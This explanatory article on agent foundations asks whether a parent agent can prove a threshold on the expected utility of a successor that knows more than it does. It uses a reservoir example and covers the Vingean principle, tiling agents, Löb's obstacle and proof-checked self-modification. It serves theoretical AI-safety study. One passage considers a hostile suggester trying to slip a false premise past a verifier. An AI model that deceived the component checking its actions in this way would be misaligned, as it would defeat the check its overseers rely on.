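# Can an agent verify the expected utility of a successor that knows more than it does?

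## A parent, a better-informed successor and a utility threshold

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants. Agent foundations studies agents that have to reason about other agents and themselves. One problem on the border of the two fields concerns an agent that leaves the acting to another agent or to a changed version of itself, for example by building a machine, appointing a deputy or rewriting its own program. The agent that makes this decision is the *parent*, and the agent that acts later is the *successor*.

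The successor will often know more by the time it acts than the parent did, which is usually the reason for having a successor. The parent therefore cannot foresee what the successor will do, and may want some assurance before it gives up control. The assurance considered here is a *threshold guarantee*, a proof from the parent's own beliefs that the successor's expected utility will be at least some stated number t.

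### Expected utility in a small case

Suppose a parent looks after a reservoir above a village and has to leave for the night. It can leave the gate shut, or it can hand control of the gate to a successor, which will read an upstream gauge at midnight and then either open the gate or leave it shut. A shut gate is the *default*, the outcome if the successor takes no action. The parent will never see the reading, so the reading is *hidden information*, something the successor knows when it acts but the agent judging the action does not. The parent has beliefs about what the gauge might show and what would happen after each reading. The figures below are illustrative.

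| Reading | Parent's probability | Utility if the gate opens | Utility if the gate stays shut |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.2 | 6 | 0 |
| Middle | 0.3 | 8 | 5 |
| Low | 0.5 | 4 | 10 |

*Utility* is a number assigned to each outcome, higher for outcomes that the parent prefers. On this scale, the parent prefers one gamble to another exactly when the first has the higher average utility. If the reading is high and the gate is shut, the village floods, which has utility 0. If the reading is low and the gate is open, water goes to waste before a dry summer, which has utility 4.

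*Expected utility* is the average of the possible utilities, each weighted by its probability. U(open) is the utility if the gate opens whatever the reading, and U(shut) is the utility if it stays shut whatever the reading. Then E[U(open)] = 0.2 × 6 + 0.3 × 8 + 0.5 × 4 = 5.6, and E[U(shut)] = 0.2 × 0 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.5 × 10 = 6.5, so a parent with no successor would leave the gate shut.

A *conditional expectation* is the same kind of average, taken only over the cases where a condition holds, with their probabilities scaled up to sum to one. For example, the probability that the reading is not low is 0.5. Given that condition, a high reading has probability 0.4 and a middle reading 0.6. So E[U(open) | not low] = 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 8 = 7.2, while E[U(shut) | not low] = 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 5 = 3. If the parent learned that the reading was not low, its preference would reverse.

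Under the *law of total expectation*, E[X] is the sum of P(Bᵢ) × E[X | Bᵢ] when exactly one of the conditions B₁, B₂, … must hold. Let S be whatever the successor does, and suppose it opens the gate unless the reading is low. Then E[U(S)] = 0.5 × 7.2 + 0.5 × 10 = 8.6. All of these figures are the parent's estimates, including the conditional ones, which are what it would expect if it learned the reading. In *Understanding Trust*, a paper on when agents keep their properties over time, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) use the same identity to divide an agent's decision into branches, one for each thing it might observe.

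If t is 8, the parent has its guarantee for this successor, even though a fixed plan to open the gate or to leave it shut would have an expected utility below 8.

### Approving a design without knowing its moves

That calculation assumed that the parent knows what the successor would do at each reading. This is easy to know with three readings and two actions, but harder when the successor faces millions of possible situations or works out its actions by means the parent could not carry out itself. The *Vingean principle*, named after the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, requires a parent to establish trust without knowing the successor's particular actions in advance. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), explained why in the abstract of a 2015 report, reproduced in MIRI's *New report*. An agent that could predict its smarter successors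 in detail, they argued, would already be as smart as they are.

The standard example is Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that played Garry Kasparov. As Yudkowsky describes the case in *Vingean reflection*, its programmers did not know which moves it would make or how Kasparov would reply. They did know how it searched the tree of possible continuations, and this justified an abstract belief that it would try to win, and try effectively. That belief was enough for them to run it, but it was not a proof and did not give a probability of winning. A threshold guarantee therefore requires much more than the programmers had.

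The principle does not cover every successor. Arbital's *Vingean reflection*, another copy of the same entry, adds a one-line version that includes the word "usually". That qualification is right, because anyone who installs a thermostat can predict exactly when it will switch on. The principle still matters for a general theory of successors, because a method that works only for successors as simple as thermostats will fail when the successor is useful for its intelligence.

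In formal work, the principle becomes a rule that the parent may refer to the successor's actions only through the quantifiers "for every" and "there is". For example, the parent may rely on the sentence "for every reading o and every action a, if the successor responds to o with a, then E[U(a) | o] is at least E[U(shut) | o]". It never has to substitute a specific action for a. It may not rely on the sentence "at a high reading the successor will open the gate". *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014) uses a condition of the same form. Whenever the successor responds to an observation with an action, either that action is the successor's fallback or there is a proof that it yields at least as much expected utility as the fallback.

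The reservoir example shows what a parent can conclude from such a sentence. If the parent knows only that, at each reading, the successor's expected utility is at least that of keeping the gate shut, it can average over the readings and conclude that E[U(S)] is at least 6.5. To conclude that E[U(S)] is 8.6, it would need to know that the successor picks the better action every time. It would also need the value of the better action at each reading, which here means working out the successor's decisions itself. Demski and colleagues run into the same difficulty in a proof that requires the agent to estimate the value of its future choice as accurately as if it already knew the choice. They call this almost a violation of the principle. A threshold is easier to verify because the parent needs only a lower bound on the successor's expected utility. How high a bound it can prove depends on how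 much it knows about the successor's design.

### What exactly the parent checks

The phrase "the successor will do well" can stand for several different claims, and much of the subject turns on the difference between them.

The parent might check each action using its own present estimate of expected utility. In the reservoir case, it would compare 5.6 for opening the gate with 6.5 for leaving it shut. If it allowed only actions it currently estimated to be at least as good as the default, it would never allow the gate to open, and the midnight reading would be useless.

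The parent might instead check each action assuming the successor chose it. The successor opens the gate only when the reading is not low, so its choice gives the parent information about the reading. Opening is now clearly the better action, since E[U(open) | S = open] is 7.2, compared with 3 for keeping the gate shut on those same nights.

The parent might instead check the successor's whole *policy*, its plan for how to respond to each possible observation, and consider only the expected utility E[U(S)], which is 8.6.

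These checks can disagree even about a successor that behaves perfectly. With t at 8, the policy passes, but opening the gate fails because its expected utility, given that the successor chose it, is 7.2. If the parent therefore forbids opening, the gate stays shut every night and the policy's expected utility drops to 6.5, which is below the threshold. Nights with a high or middle reading are bad whatever anyone does, so requiring each action to exceed t penalises the successor for acting on those readings. However, if every action does exceed t given that the successor chose it, then the policy does too, by the law of total expectation.

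Checking actions by present estimate is unsafe as well as wasteful. Suppose a successor reads the gauge correctly but uses it backwards, opening the gate when the reading is low and leaving it shut otherwise. With t at 5.5, both actions pass, because the parent's present estimates for them are 5.6 and 6.5. Yet the policy's expected utility is 0.2 × 0 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.5 × 4 = 3.5, which is below t. To rule out such a successor, the parent needs some belief about its judgement. One candidate is Total Trust, the condition that, for any quantity, if the parent learned that the successor expects it to be at least t, the parent would expect that too.

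Judging single actions can lead to different choices from judging whole policies, even when no measurement is involved. Demski and colleagues describe an agent that must press a red or a green button twice. Its memory of the first press is erased before the second, though it knows then that it is on the second press. Two greens pay $10, two reds pay $5 and a mixture pays nothing. Suppose an agent judges one press at a time and gives, for illustration, probability 0.8 to its other press being red. It values red at $4 and green at $2, so it presses red. An agent that judges the policy as a whole presses green both times. Each step of the one-press reasoning is correct given what the agent expects of itself, but that expectation makes it miss the $10.

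A threshold guarantee also differs from what Demski and colleagues mean by trust. They define one agent as trusting another when, given the opportunity and a specified set of possible modifications, the first does not prefer to modify the second. A successor that opened the gate only at a high reading would score 7.7, which meets a threshold of 7, but the parent would still want to modify it to open the gate at a middle reading too. If the threshold t were 9, a successor following the best possible policy would score only 8.6, so the parent would have no guarantee even though it had nothing to modify.

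### How a successor comes to know more

The successor *observes* the midnight reading. Before it leaves, the parent can list the possible readings, give each a probability and say what it would expect after each one. The averaging above needs nothing else from the parent. Soares likewise assumes a finite set of observations the successor might make.

A successor may also know more because it has *computed* more. Suppose there is no gauge, and the parent already has the rainfall records and a sound model of the river but no time to run the model. The successor runs it overnight. Everything the successor then knows follows from what the parent knew, but the successor is still the better judge of when to open the gate. Deep Blue's programmers could see the same board as the machine, and its advantage over them came from searching. An agent gains the same kind of advantage over its earlier self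 by thinking for longer. Yudkowsky gives the example of a chess player deciding whether to spend another minute on a move. The player would not do so if it expected its further thoughts to aim at losing, yet it cannot predict those thoughts.

The parent's uncertainty in such cases is *logical uncertainty*, uncertainty about what follows from facts it already has. Demski and colleagues, who prefer the name "computational uncertainty", explain why the method that works for a gauge is hard to apply here. What an agent knows depends on which inferences it has had time to draw, and inferences range from easy to hard, with no sharp line between the known and the unknown. It is not obvious what should replace the list of readings.

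One part of a successor can also have information that another part lacks. The agents that Soares studies have a suggester, which searches for an action together with a proof that the action is good enough, and a verifier, which carries out the action if and only if the proof is valid. In his version the proof takes the observation as given, so both parts work from the same facts. If only the suggester sees the gauge, the verifier has to judge a proposal to open the gate without the reading. The verifier is then in much the same position as the parent judging the successor, except that it has a particular proposal to judge, and that proposal may be a clue to what the gauge showed.

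### Where the question comes from

The problem took shape at MIRI, an organisation that studies the theory of safe artificial intelligence. Its researchers wanted to know whether a machine able to rewrite itself would keep its goals when it did so. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff developed a first formal account, refined it with Mihaly Barasz and Paul Christiano at workshops in November 2012 and April 2013, and released it in draft as Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*. They called agents "tiling" if they approve the construction of very similar agents, with similar goals, so that the design repeats like tiles across a floor. Their agents acted on formal proofs, so they faced the *Löbian obstacle*. A consistent theory cannot prove in general that whatever it proves is true, so a parent cannot rely on such a proof to trust a successor that reasons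 in the same theory.

The following year, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) added utilities and probabilities in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*. Their agents are uncertain about which environment they inhabit but still reason with formal logic. They acknowledged that this was unrealistic and that logic is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical world, but argued that it is a natural one for reasoning about the source code of a future version of oneself. They also expected many features of their analysis to have counterparts in frameworks without proofs. Soares then carried their result over to causal graphs, diagrams that show which variables influence which.

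*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, by Soares and Fallenstein, set out MIRI's research agenda. It listed Vingean reflection and logical uncertainty as separate topics, though a successor that has computed more than its parent falls under both. The 2015 report on Vingean reflection ended this first period with mixed conclusions. According to the abstract in MIRI's announcement, expected-utility maximisation, the usual model of a rational agent, did not satisfy the Vingean principle. Agents that rely on proofs did better and were the best formal model then available, but real agents were unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on proofs.

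Abram Demski returned to the problem in 2024, this time for agents that maximise expected utility. He and his co-authors start from Stuart Armstrong's 2013 remark that Löb's theorem, the source of the earlier obstacle, does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. Armstrong had not proved that any such agent tiles. In March 2025 Demski and colleagues published theorems on when an agent of this kind has no strict preference for modifying itself, which they described as preliminary mathematical sketches.

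## Proofs that a successor will reach a fixed goal

Fallenstein and Soares argued in 2015 that expected-utility maximisation, as theorists usually model it, fails the Vingean principle. To value building a successor, a parent in the usual model works backwards, finding the successor's best action for each possible observation and averaging the resulting utilities. The reservoir's figure of 8.6 was calculated this way, which required the parent to make every decision the successor would face.

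The model permits this because it ignores the computation that thinking requires. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the problems of agents that are part of the world they reason about, traces the difficulty to *logical omniscience*, the assumption built into Bayesian decision theory that an agent already knows every consequence of its beliefs. A logically omniscient parent may be unsure what the gauge will show, but it can always tell what a known program will do with the reading. If we dropped the assumption and gave the parent probabilities for the successor's moves, the model would need a way to handle logical uncertainty.

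A formal proof can cover every case without examining any of them. For example, one can prove that the square of every even number is divisible by four without listing the squares. In the same way, a parent might prove something about every action its successor could take without finding out which one it will take. According to the abstract in MIRI's announcement, this is why Fallenstein and Soares concentrated on agents that use formal proofs to reason about their successors.

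### The parent's proof about its successor

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 draft replaces utility with a goal G, a statement about the world that is either true or false. For the reservoir, G might be "the village stays dry tonight". Parent and successor both reason in a formal theory T, a set of axioms and rules of inference whose proofs a machine can check line by line. The formula □φ means "T contains a proof of φ". A theory with enough arithmetic can express such statements about itself, because numbers can encode its proofs.

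The schema has three steps.

1. The successor takes an action b only after finding a proof in T that b achieves G. If it finds no proof, it does nothing and the default follows.
2. The parent studies the successor's design and proves that it obeys this rule. For every action b, if the successor does b, then □(b achieves G).
3. The parent concludes that, for every action b, if the successor does b, then G.

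The draft's own version also allows actions that provably change nothing important, and it requires a separate proof that a successor that does nothing leaves things as they were.

The parent can carry out step 2 even if the successor is much cleverer. It can inspect the code that controls the motors and confirm that they move only after a proof checker has accepted a proof. The parent does not have to understand how the successor searches for proofs or specify any particular action.

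If the parent could reach step 3, it would have a strict threshold guarantee. Let G be "utility is at least t", and suppose that T and the gauge reading determine the utilities in the reservoir table. Set t to 6. When the reading is high or middle, the successor can prove that opening the gate achieves G. When the reading is low, it cannot find such a proof, so the gate stays shut, for a utility of 10. Utility is at least 6 every night, and expected utility is 8.6.

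The result is worse when t is 8. On a night with a high reading, neither action reaches a utility of 8, so the successor does nothing and the village floods. Expected utility falls to 0.3 × 8 + 0.5 × 10 = 7.4, which is below the threshold, even though the successor opens the gate only when doing so achieves G. A fixed goal does not distinguish a near miss from a disaster, and the proof covers only the nights on which the successor acts. *Embedded Agency* notes that results on Vingean reflection so far apply only to restricted decision procedures such as *satisficers*, which look for a good enough option instead of the best one.

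The harder problem is getting from step 2 to step 3. The parent knows that a proof of "b achieves G" will exist whenever the successor does b, but it does not have that proof. So it needs the principle that if T proves "b achieves G", then b does achieve G. Most people would readily grant this, especially for a theory whose axioms they already accept.

### Löb's theorem

For a theory T and a statement φ, the formula "□φ → φ" means that if T can prove φ, then φ is true. The logician Martin Löb proved in 1955 that any T with enough arithmetic can prove this formula only when it can already prove φ.

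Besides sentences that refer to their own provability, the proof needs three properties of □, which *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) calls the Löb conditions. First, if T proves a statement, T also proves that the statement is provable in T. Second, if T proves an implication and its first half, T proves the second half, and T can prove this fact about itself. Third, T proves "□φ → □□φ" for every φ.

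For any statement φ, Gödel's method of self-reference produces a sentence L that T proves equivalent to "□L → φ".

1. By the construction of L, T proves L → (□L → φ).
2. T can prove that it proves this, and can distribute □ across the arrows. The result is □L → (□□L → □φ).
3. T also proves □L → □□L, so it proves □L → □φ.
4. Now suppose T proves □φ → φ. Then it proves □L → φ.
5. But "□L → φ" is equivalent to L, so T proves L, and therefore also □L.
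6. From □L and □L → φ, T proves φ.

The argument applies to any statement φ. If T proved "□(0 = 1) → 0 = 1", it would prove 0 = 1. A consistent theory therefore cannot contain the general principle that its own theorems are true. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is a special case, since "□(0 = 1) → 0 = 1" amounts to the claim that T is consistent.

For the parent, φ is "b achieves G". A parent that reasons in T can infer that a statement is true from the successor's proof of it only if T already proves the statement without appealing to the successor's proof. This is the Löbian obstacle in this setting. It defeats the purpose of building a better reasoner, because the parent can rely on the successor's reasoning only for conclusions it could reach on its own.

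Löb's theorem is an obstacle only when the parent must approve the successor's conclusion in advance, knowing just that some proof of it will exist. If the successor sent its proof back before acting, the parent could check each line and accept the conclusion.

### A chain of weaker theories

A parent can overcome the obstacle by reasoning in a stronger theory than its successor. Let T₀ be the successor's theory, and let T₁ be T₀ plus the principle that whatever T₀ proves is true. A parent that uses T₁ can complete step 3 for a successor that uses T₀, but that successor cannot approve another one that uses T₀. Each further successor requires the parent's theory to be extended once more in the same way, so the parent would need T₁₀₀ to start a line of 100 successors. The last agent would have no weaker theory to give a successor of its own.

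Starting from an infinite level does not help. A parent whose theory includes all of T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on must pick a particular Tₙ for its successor, and after that only n steps remain. Any higher starting point also runs out after finitely many steps, because there is no infinite descending sequence of ordinals, the numbers that continue counting past infinity.

Each step down also reduces what an agent can prove. Goodstein sequences, for example, are sequences of whole numbers that follow a simple rule and can grow enormously before reaching zero. Peano arithmetic, the usual formal theory of whole numbers, can prove that the sequence reaches zero for any particular starting number, but not for all starting numbers at once. Adding the principle that Peano arithmetic's theorems are true makes the general statement provable. A parent using this stronger theory may therefore have to build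 a successor that cannot prove the general statement.

Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar later implemented a principle of this kind in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL* (2015), using HOL4, a program for building and checking proofs in higher-order logic (HOL). They assumed that there is a large cardinal, an infinite set so big that the ordinary axioms do not guarantee its existence, and used it to construct a model of HOL inside HOL. Whatever HOL proves is true in that model, and they made sure that a statement had the same meaning inside the model as outside it. Together, these two facts give the principle "if φ is provable, then φ". As with T₁, the extra strength came from an extra assumption. To extend the method to a technique called model polymorphism, they had to assume an infinite hierarchy of large cardinals.

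### Partial escapes

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two consistent ways to avoid this loss of strength, but both give an agent undesirable beliefs. One reverses the chain, so that each theory Tₙ includes the principle that the theorems of Tₙ₊₁ are true. Without a restriction, this is inconsistent, because T₀ can prove that all its own proofs carry over to T₁, and therefore that its own theorems are true. They therefore applied the principle only when n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in standard set theory. T₀ can verify this condition for any given n but cannot prove that it holds for all n. The resulting construction is consistent, but T₀ proves that the condition fails for some n, so the agent believes that set theory is inconsistent.

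Their other construction, the *parametric* theory, lets parent and successor use the same theory. It adds a constant κ (kappa), which stands for some whole number that the theory does not specify. If κ is above 0 and the theory proves φ, then φ holds with κ − 1 in place of κ. So when the successor proves that its action is safe for κ steps, the parent can conclude, provided κ is above 0, that the action is safe for κ − 1 steps. Löb's theorem does not cause a problem here because the theory cannot prove that κ is above 0, and so never proves "□φ → φ" without that condition. The theory is consistent because the new axiom holds trivially when κ is 0, and if the axioms hold with κ at some number, they also hold with κ at the next. Someone outside the system can take κ to be as large as they like, and so can expect safety for as many steps as they like. κ is odd, though, because it does not measure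 time or count agents, and it is hard to say what a belief about κ would mean. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff presented the theory as a technical demonstration, not as a realistic way for an agent to reason.

Other researchers have changed the logic itself. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* argues that standard assumptions about knowledge and belief become inconsistent once agents can form self-referential sentences, and proposes two replacement logics intended to avoid this. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) still holds that the obstacle rules out fully certifying a successor. It describes probabilistic reflection as a partial workaround and aims for approximate trust over a limited period.

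Assuming that a successor is reliable causes a different problem. *Embedded Agency* describes agents that trust their future selves without a reason. They tend to be consistent, but they put tasks off forever, which is known as the procrastination paradox. Suppose the goal is for someone to press a button eventually. Today's agent reasons that its successor will make sure the button gets pressed, so it doesn't need to press it itself. Each successor reasons the same way, and nobody ever presses the button.

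### When the successor has sensed something

So far the successor may have been better than the parent at finding proofs, but it has had no extra facts. Section 6 of Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's draft adds sensors. Suppose the successor reads the gauge at midnight and learns s, the statement that the river is high. It adds s to its premises and proves that opening the gate will keep the village dry. The parent could not have proved s that evening, and on most nights s is false. Even a parent with a stronger theory cannot vouch for the successor's conclusion, because the principle "whatever T proves is true" does not cover a proof that also uses s.

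One repair is to include the sensed fact in the action criterion, so that after sensing s, the successor may do b only if T itself proves "if s, then b achieves G". The successor can still take any action it could justify from T and s together, because T and s together prove a conclusion exactly when T proves that s implies it. Suppose the parent can get past the Löbian obstacle and rely on the theorems of T. It then knows, for every s and b, that if the successor senses s and does b, s implies that b achieves G. If the parent can also prove that the sensor registers only true statements, it can conclude that the successor's action achieves G. This argument covers every s and b, so the parent doesn't have to predict the reading or the action.

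The other repair is to prove a lemma that everything the successor believes is true. The parent proves it by induction on the successor's reasoning steps. Each belief is an axiom, a sensor reading, or an inference from earlier beliefs. If the axioms are true and the sensor is accurate, beliefs of the first two kinds are true. The rules of inference derive only truths from truths, so the inferred beliefs are true too, including the belief that opening the gate achieves G.

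The lemma suits a successor that keeps observing and stores its conclusions, because the parent does not need to know which observations went into a given proof. However, it requires more of the parent's theory, which must prove that the axioms of T are true. If T could prove this about itself, it would also prove that all its theorems are true, which Löb's theorem rules out for any consistent theory. The lemma therefore accommodates the successor's new observations but does not remove the Löbian obstacle, so the parent still needs a stronger theory or one of the partial escapes.

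Both repairs also rely on an accurate sensor. If the gauge sometimes sticks, the successor can instead reason from the premise "the gauge shows high", which is true even when the gauge is stuck. But it then has to prove that opening the gate will keep the village dry whenever the gauge shows high, and it may find no proof because the gauge might be stuck. An agent that acts only on proofs would then do nothing, even if the gauge were right 999 times in 1,000.

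### Why hidden information does no harm to a proof

Once the sensor is known to be accurate, the parent can safely remain ignorant of the reading, because proof is *monotonic*, which means that whatever follows from a set of premises still follows when more are added. No further truth can overturn a conclusion validly proved from true premises. Further information can, however, overturn an expectation that was correct given the earlier information, as when learning that the reading was not low reversed the parent's preference about the gate.

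The parent therefore does not need to ask how the successor found its proof, what else it knew or why it chose this action over another. For the same reason, a suggester and a verifier can safely divide the work, although this fails when expected utilities replace proofs. If the verifier checks that the premises are true and that each line follows, it does not matter how much more the suggester knows. Even a hostile suggester can only choose among actions that achieve G. It could still choose the one that the parent would like least on other grounds, so G has to include everything the parent cares about.

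Yudkowsky and Herreshoff give an example involving registers, the cells in which a computer stores numbers. It uses a sum of 8, a product of 12 and payoffs of 20, 0 and −1000. The version below keeps those figures, but the other details are added for illustration.

Two registers hold positive whole numbers, and the successor may try to name the larger one or stay silent. A correct answer has a utility of 20, a wrong one has a utility of −1000, and silence, the default, has a utility of 0. The goal is a utility of 20. The parent does not know what the registers hold, but the successor will sense that the numbers have a sum of 8 and a product of 12. If one number is x, the other is 8 − x, so x(8 − x) = 12. This rearranges to x² − 8x + 12 = 0, which factors as (x − 2)(x − 6) = 0. The numbers are therefore 2 and 6, and the successor can prove that answering "6" achieves a utility of 20.

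Suppose a verifier inside the successor has seen only the sum, 8. The possible pairs are 7 and 1, 6 and 2, 5 and 3, or 4 and 4. If the verifier thinks them equally likely, its expected payoff from answering "6" is ¼ × 20 − ¾ × 1000 = −745, so the answer looks bad to it. The suggester then submits an algebraic proof that if the sum is 8 and the product is 12, answering "6" yields 20. The verifier can check the algebra, and if it can also confirm that the sensor reported a product of 12, it can approve the answer.

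A hostile suggester that wanted the verifier to answer "5" would fail, because 5 cannot be proved from the sum alone, and the sum and the true product together prove 6. To succeed, the suggester would have to pass off a false premise, such as a product of 15, which the verifier's check on the premises is meant to prevent. Nothing stored elsewhere in the machine could make 6 the wrong answer.

Hidden information can still reduce the payoff from 20 to 0, because a verifier that cannot confirm the product must reject the proof and stay silent. But the verifier's ignorance never leads to the payoff of −1000.

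### Self-modifications that carry proofs

The idea that a machine should rewrite itself only when it has a proof is older than the work on tiling. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) cites Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine of 2003, which can rewrite any part of its own code once an internal proof search has justified the change. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin (2026) argues that such designs are becoming practical because large language models can propose changes together with proofs, and proof checkers have become usable at scale. The proposer can be an untrusted person, model or search procedure, because only a small mechanical checker, which Amin calls a gate, needs to be trustworthy.

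Amin's worked example is a tower of interpreters, which are programs that run other programs. Each interpreter runs the one below it, and a user's program sits at the bottom. The user's program can propose a change to the rule that the interpreter above it uses to apply functions. The proposal must come with a proof, checked in the theorem prover Lean, that the change is a *conservative extension*, which roughly means that it may add new behaviour but must not alter existing behaviour.

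One proposal let a program multiply numbers by applying the first to the rest. The checker accepted it, after which (2 3 4) evaluated to 24 and (+ 1 2) still gave 3. Another proposal would have doubled every numerical result. The checker rejected it before it could take effect, because no proof could show that it preserved existing behaviour.

Amin does not discuss Löb's theorem, but the design avoids the gap between steps 2 and 3. The checker verifies each proof before the change takes effect, so it never has to accept a conclusion merely because a proof exists. This works as long as the checker stays the same. In Amin's tower, however, the system can also change a checker's admission rules if the checker one level up approves. Someone who wants assurance about all future versions then has to reason about checkers whose rules do not yet exist. Amin lists the proof theory of repeated reflection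 among the open questions.

Amin's checker also protects a narrower property than a goal or a utility threshold. A conservative extension preserves what the system already did, good or bad, so the checker would reject the doubling rule even if the user needed every result doubled. To guarantee a threshold by the same method, the proposer would have to prove something about the utility of the change. For a successor that acts on a river or a village, that would require premises about the world that are certain enough to use in a proof.

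## Expected-utility guarantees when parent and successor share a prior

An agent that acts only on proofs does nothing if its gauge might be stuck, but a successor that weighs probabilities can still act. Suppose the gauge reads high, and the successor gives probability 0.999 to a high river and 0.001 to a low one. On the reservoir figures, opening the gate has an expected utility of 0.999 × 6 + 0.001 × 4 = 5.998. Leaving it shut has an expected utility of 0.001 × 10 = 0.01, so the successor opens the gate.

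Yudkowsky and Herreshoff took a first step in this direction in their 2013 draft, which also extends their approach from goals to expected utility. They called the extension "very crude".

Unlike a proof, an expectation can reverse when an agent learns more, so the parent needs a new argument for trusting a successor that knows more than it does. The argument is simplest when the two share a *prior*, the probabilities an agent assigns before it observes anything.

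### The threshold theorem

Let i be whatever the successor observes, and let b(i) be the action it takes after observing i. As before, S is whatever the successor does. The theorem is that if E[U(b(i)) | i] is at least t for every possible i, then E[U(S)] is at least t. The proof has four steps, most of which rely on assumptions about the successor.

1. By the law of total expectation, E[U(S)] is the sum of P(i) × E[U(S) | i], with one branch for each observation i. This assumes that exactly one of the observations will occur.
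2. In branch i, the parent replaces S with b(i). This assumes that the successor observes i only when i is true, that i alone determines its action, and that it succeeds in carrying the action out. It also assumes that handing over control does not itself change the outcome.
3. The successor takes b(i) only if it calculates that the expected utility of b(i), given i, is at least t. The parent infers that E[U(b(i)) | i] is at least t by its own probabilities too. This assumes that the successor has the parent's prior and utilities, that it updates by conditioning on i, and that it calculates correctly. It also assumes that the successor can find such an action at every i.
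4. The parent averages over the branches. Each has a value of at least t, and the probabilities sum to one, so the average is at least t.

The parent never has to name a particular observation or action, so the argument is consistent with the Vingean principle. The parent also doesn't need to know the probabilities P(i), because a weighted average of numbers that are all at least t is also at least t, whatever the weights.

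A stuck gauge can violate the assumption in step 2 that what the successor conditions on is true. If the gauge shows high but the river is not high, a successor that conditions on "the river is high" is calculating for a branch it is not in.

Step 2 also assumes that the successor's choice reveals nothing beyond i. If a suggester inside the successor used another fact to pick the action, the choice would be evidence about that fact, and E[U(b(i)) | i] could be wrong. Step 3 would fail if the successor had a different prior, because its estimates would no longer be the parent's conditional expectations.

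A parent that cannot rule out every exception also needs to know how bad the exceptions could be, even if they are unlikely. Suppose t is 5 and the successor's actions reach it except at some observations with a total probability of 0.01. If utility can never fall below 0, the parent is still guaranteed an expected utility of at least 0.99 × 5 = 4.95. If utility can fall as low as −1000, the guarantee is only 4.95 − 10 = −5.05.

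### A lock with 100 codes

Suppose a lock has 100 possible codes, from 00 to 99, and the parent thinks they are all equally likely. Opening the lock is worth 1, and failing to open it is worth 0. The successor will find the right code on a card and enter it.

The parent currently estimates that entering any particular code, such as 37, has an expected utility of 0.01, but that entering whichever code the successor enters has an expected utility of 1. For every code i, the expected utility of entering i is 1 given that the card shows i, so the theorem gives the parent a guarantee for any t up to 1.

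These figures are consistent because "37" refers to the same number whatever is on the card, while "the code the successor enters" refers to a different number for each card. The successor may enter 37, in which case both descriptions refer to the same act. If the parent learned this, its estimate for 37 would rise from 0.01 to 1.

If the parent can veto each code and refuses any action whose present expected utility is below 0.5, it refuses all 100 codes and the lock stays shut. A more lenient parent that refuses only actions that look worse than doing nothing would allow every code, since 0.01 is better than 0. But if a wrong code sets off an alarm, with a utility of −1, each code has an expected utility of 0.01 − 0.99 = −0.98. Even the lenient parent would then refuse them all, although this successor would never set off the alarm.

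The theorem helps even when the successor has only partial information. If the card shows only the last digit, ten codes remain, and each has an expected utility of 0.1 given the card. The guarantee falls to 0.1, which is still ten times what the parent could expect from choosing a code itself.

### When a fixed threshold backfires

The theorem requires the successor to have an action worth at least t after every observation. Programming the successor to meet this requirement by acting only when it can reach t, and otherwise doing nothing, can make an honest successor do worse because it knows more.

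Suppose there are two equally likely states. The only available action has a utility of 8 in the first state and 2 in the second, while doing nothing has a utility of 0 in both. An agent takes the action only if its expected utility is at least t = 5. If the agent cannot tell the states apart, it expects ½ × 8 + ½ × 2 = 5 from the action, so it acts. An agent with the same rule that can see the state acts only in the first, because the action's utility in the second is below 5. Its expected utility is ½ × 8 + ½ × 0 = 4.

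| What the agent does | Utility in the first state | Utility in the second state | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts without seeing the state | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| Sees the state and acts only if the action is worth at least 5 | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| Sees the state and maximises | 8 | 2 | 5 |

The problem is the informed agent's rule, which rejects an outcome of 2 even when the only alternative is 0. The agent has the right probabilities and makes no mistakes. An uninformed parent with a threshold of 5 would refuse to build this successor, whose expected utility is 4, even though the successor follows the parent's own rule. The design therefore fails to tile. The parent would give up to 1 unit of utility to stop the successor from seeing the state.

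A successor that maximises avoids this problem. It acts in both states and averages 5, so the parent keeps its guarantee.

The parent can also repair the rule by letting the threshold vary with the observation. If the successor's action after each observation i has an expected utility of at least t(i), then by the same proof the policy's expected utility is at least the average of t(i), weighted by P(i). In this example, thresholds of 8 and 2 would guarantee an expected utility of at least 5.

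Setting a separate threshold for every observation would be tedious, and the parent may not know what is achievable at each one. It can instead require the successor to do at least as well as some standard option at every observation. This guarantees the parent the expected utility of that option, which is 0 for the default of doing nothing and 5 for taking the action. The parent should therefore choose a standard better than inaction when it can.

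### Improving on a fallback

Fallenstein and Soares developed a rule of this kind for agents that can rewrite themselves. Their agent has a *fallback policy*, which specifies an action for each observation, and departs from it only when its suggester proves that another action is at least as good. The agent needs a definition of expected utility for these proofs, but it doesn't have to calculate the expected utility of any particular action.

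Suppose the agent is considering an action that would install a successor of the same design. It can justify the action as follows.

1. By reading the successor's program, the parent proves that at every observation the successor either takes its own fallback action or has a proof that its action is at least as good.
2. The parent assumes that the successor's theory proves only true statements. At every observation, the successor's action is then at least as good as its fallback.
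3. Averaging over the observations, the parent concludes that the successor is at least as good as the successor's fallback policy.
4. The parent separately proves that the successor's fallback policy is at least as good as its own. It follows that installing the successor is at least as good as the parent's fallback.

The Löbian obstacle arises in step 2, as it did for fixed goals; averaging causes no difficulty. Using probabilities inside the proofs does not remove the obstacle, because the agent still has to infer that the inequality holds from the fact that a proof of it exists.

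A strong fallback raises the guarantee but can make improvements hard to justify. Fallenstein and Soares note that their design becomes essentially a Gödel machine if the fallback itself uses a suggester and verifier to choose later actions. It would then be very difficult for the suggester to prove that anything else was at least as good as the fallback.

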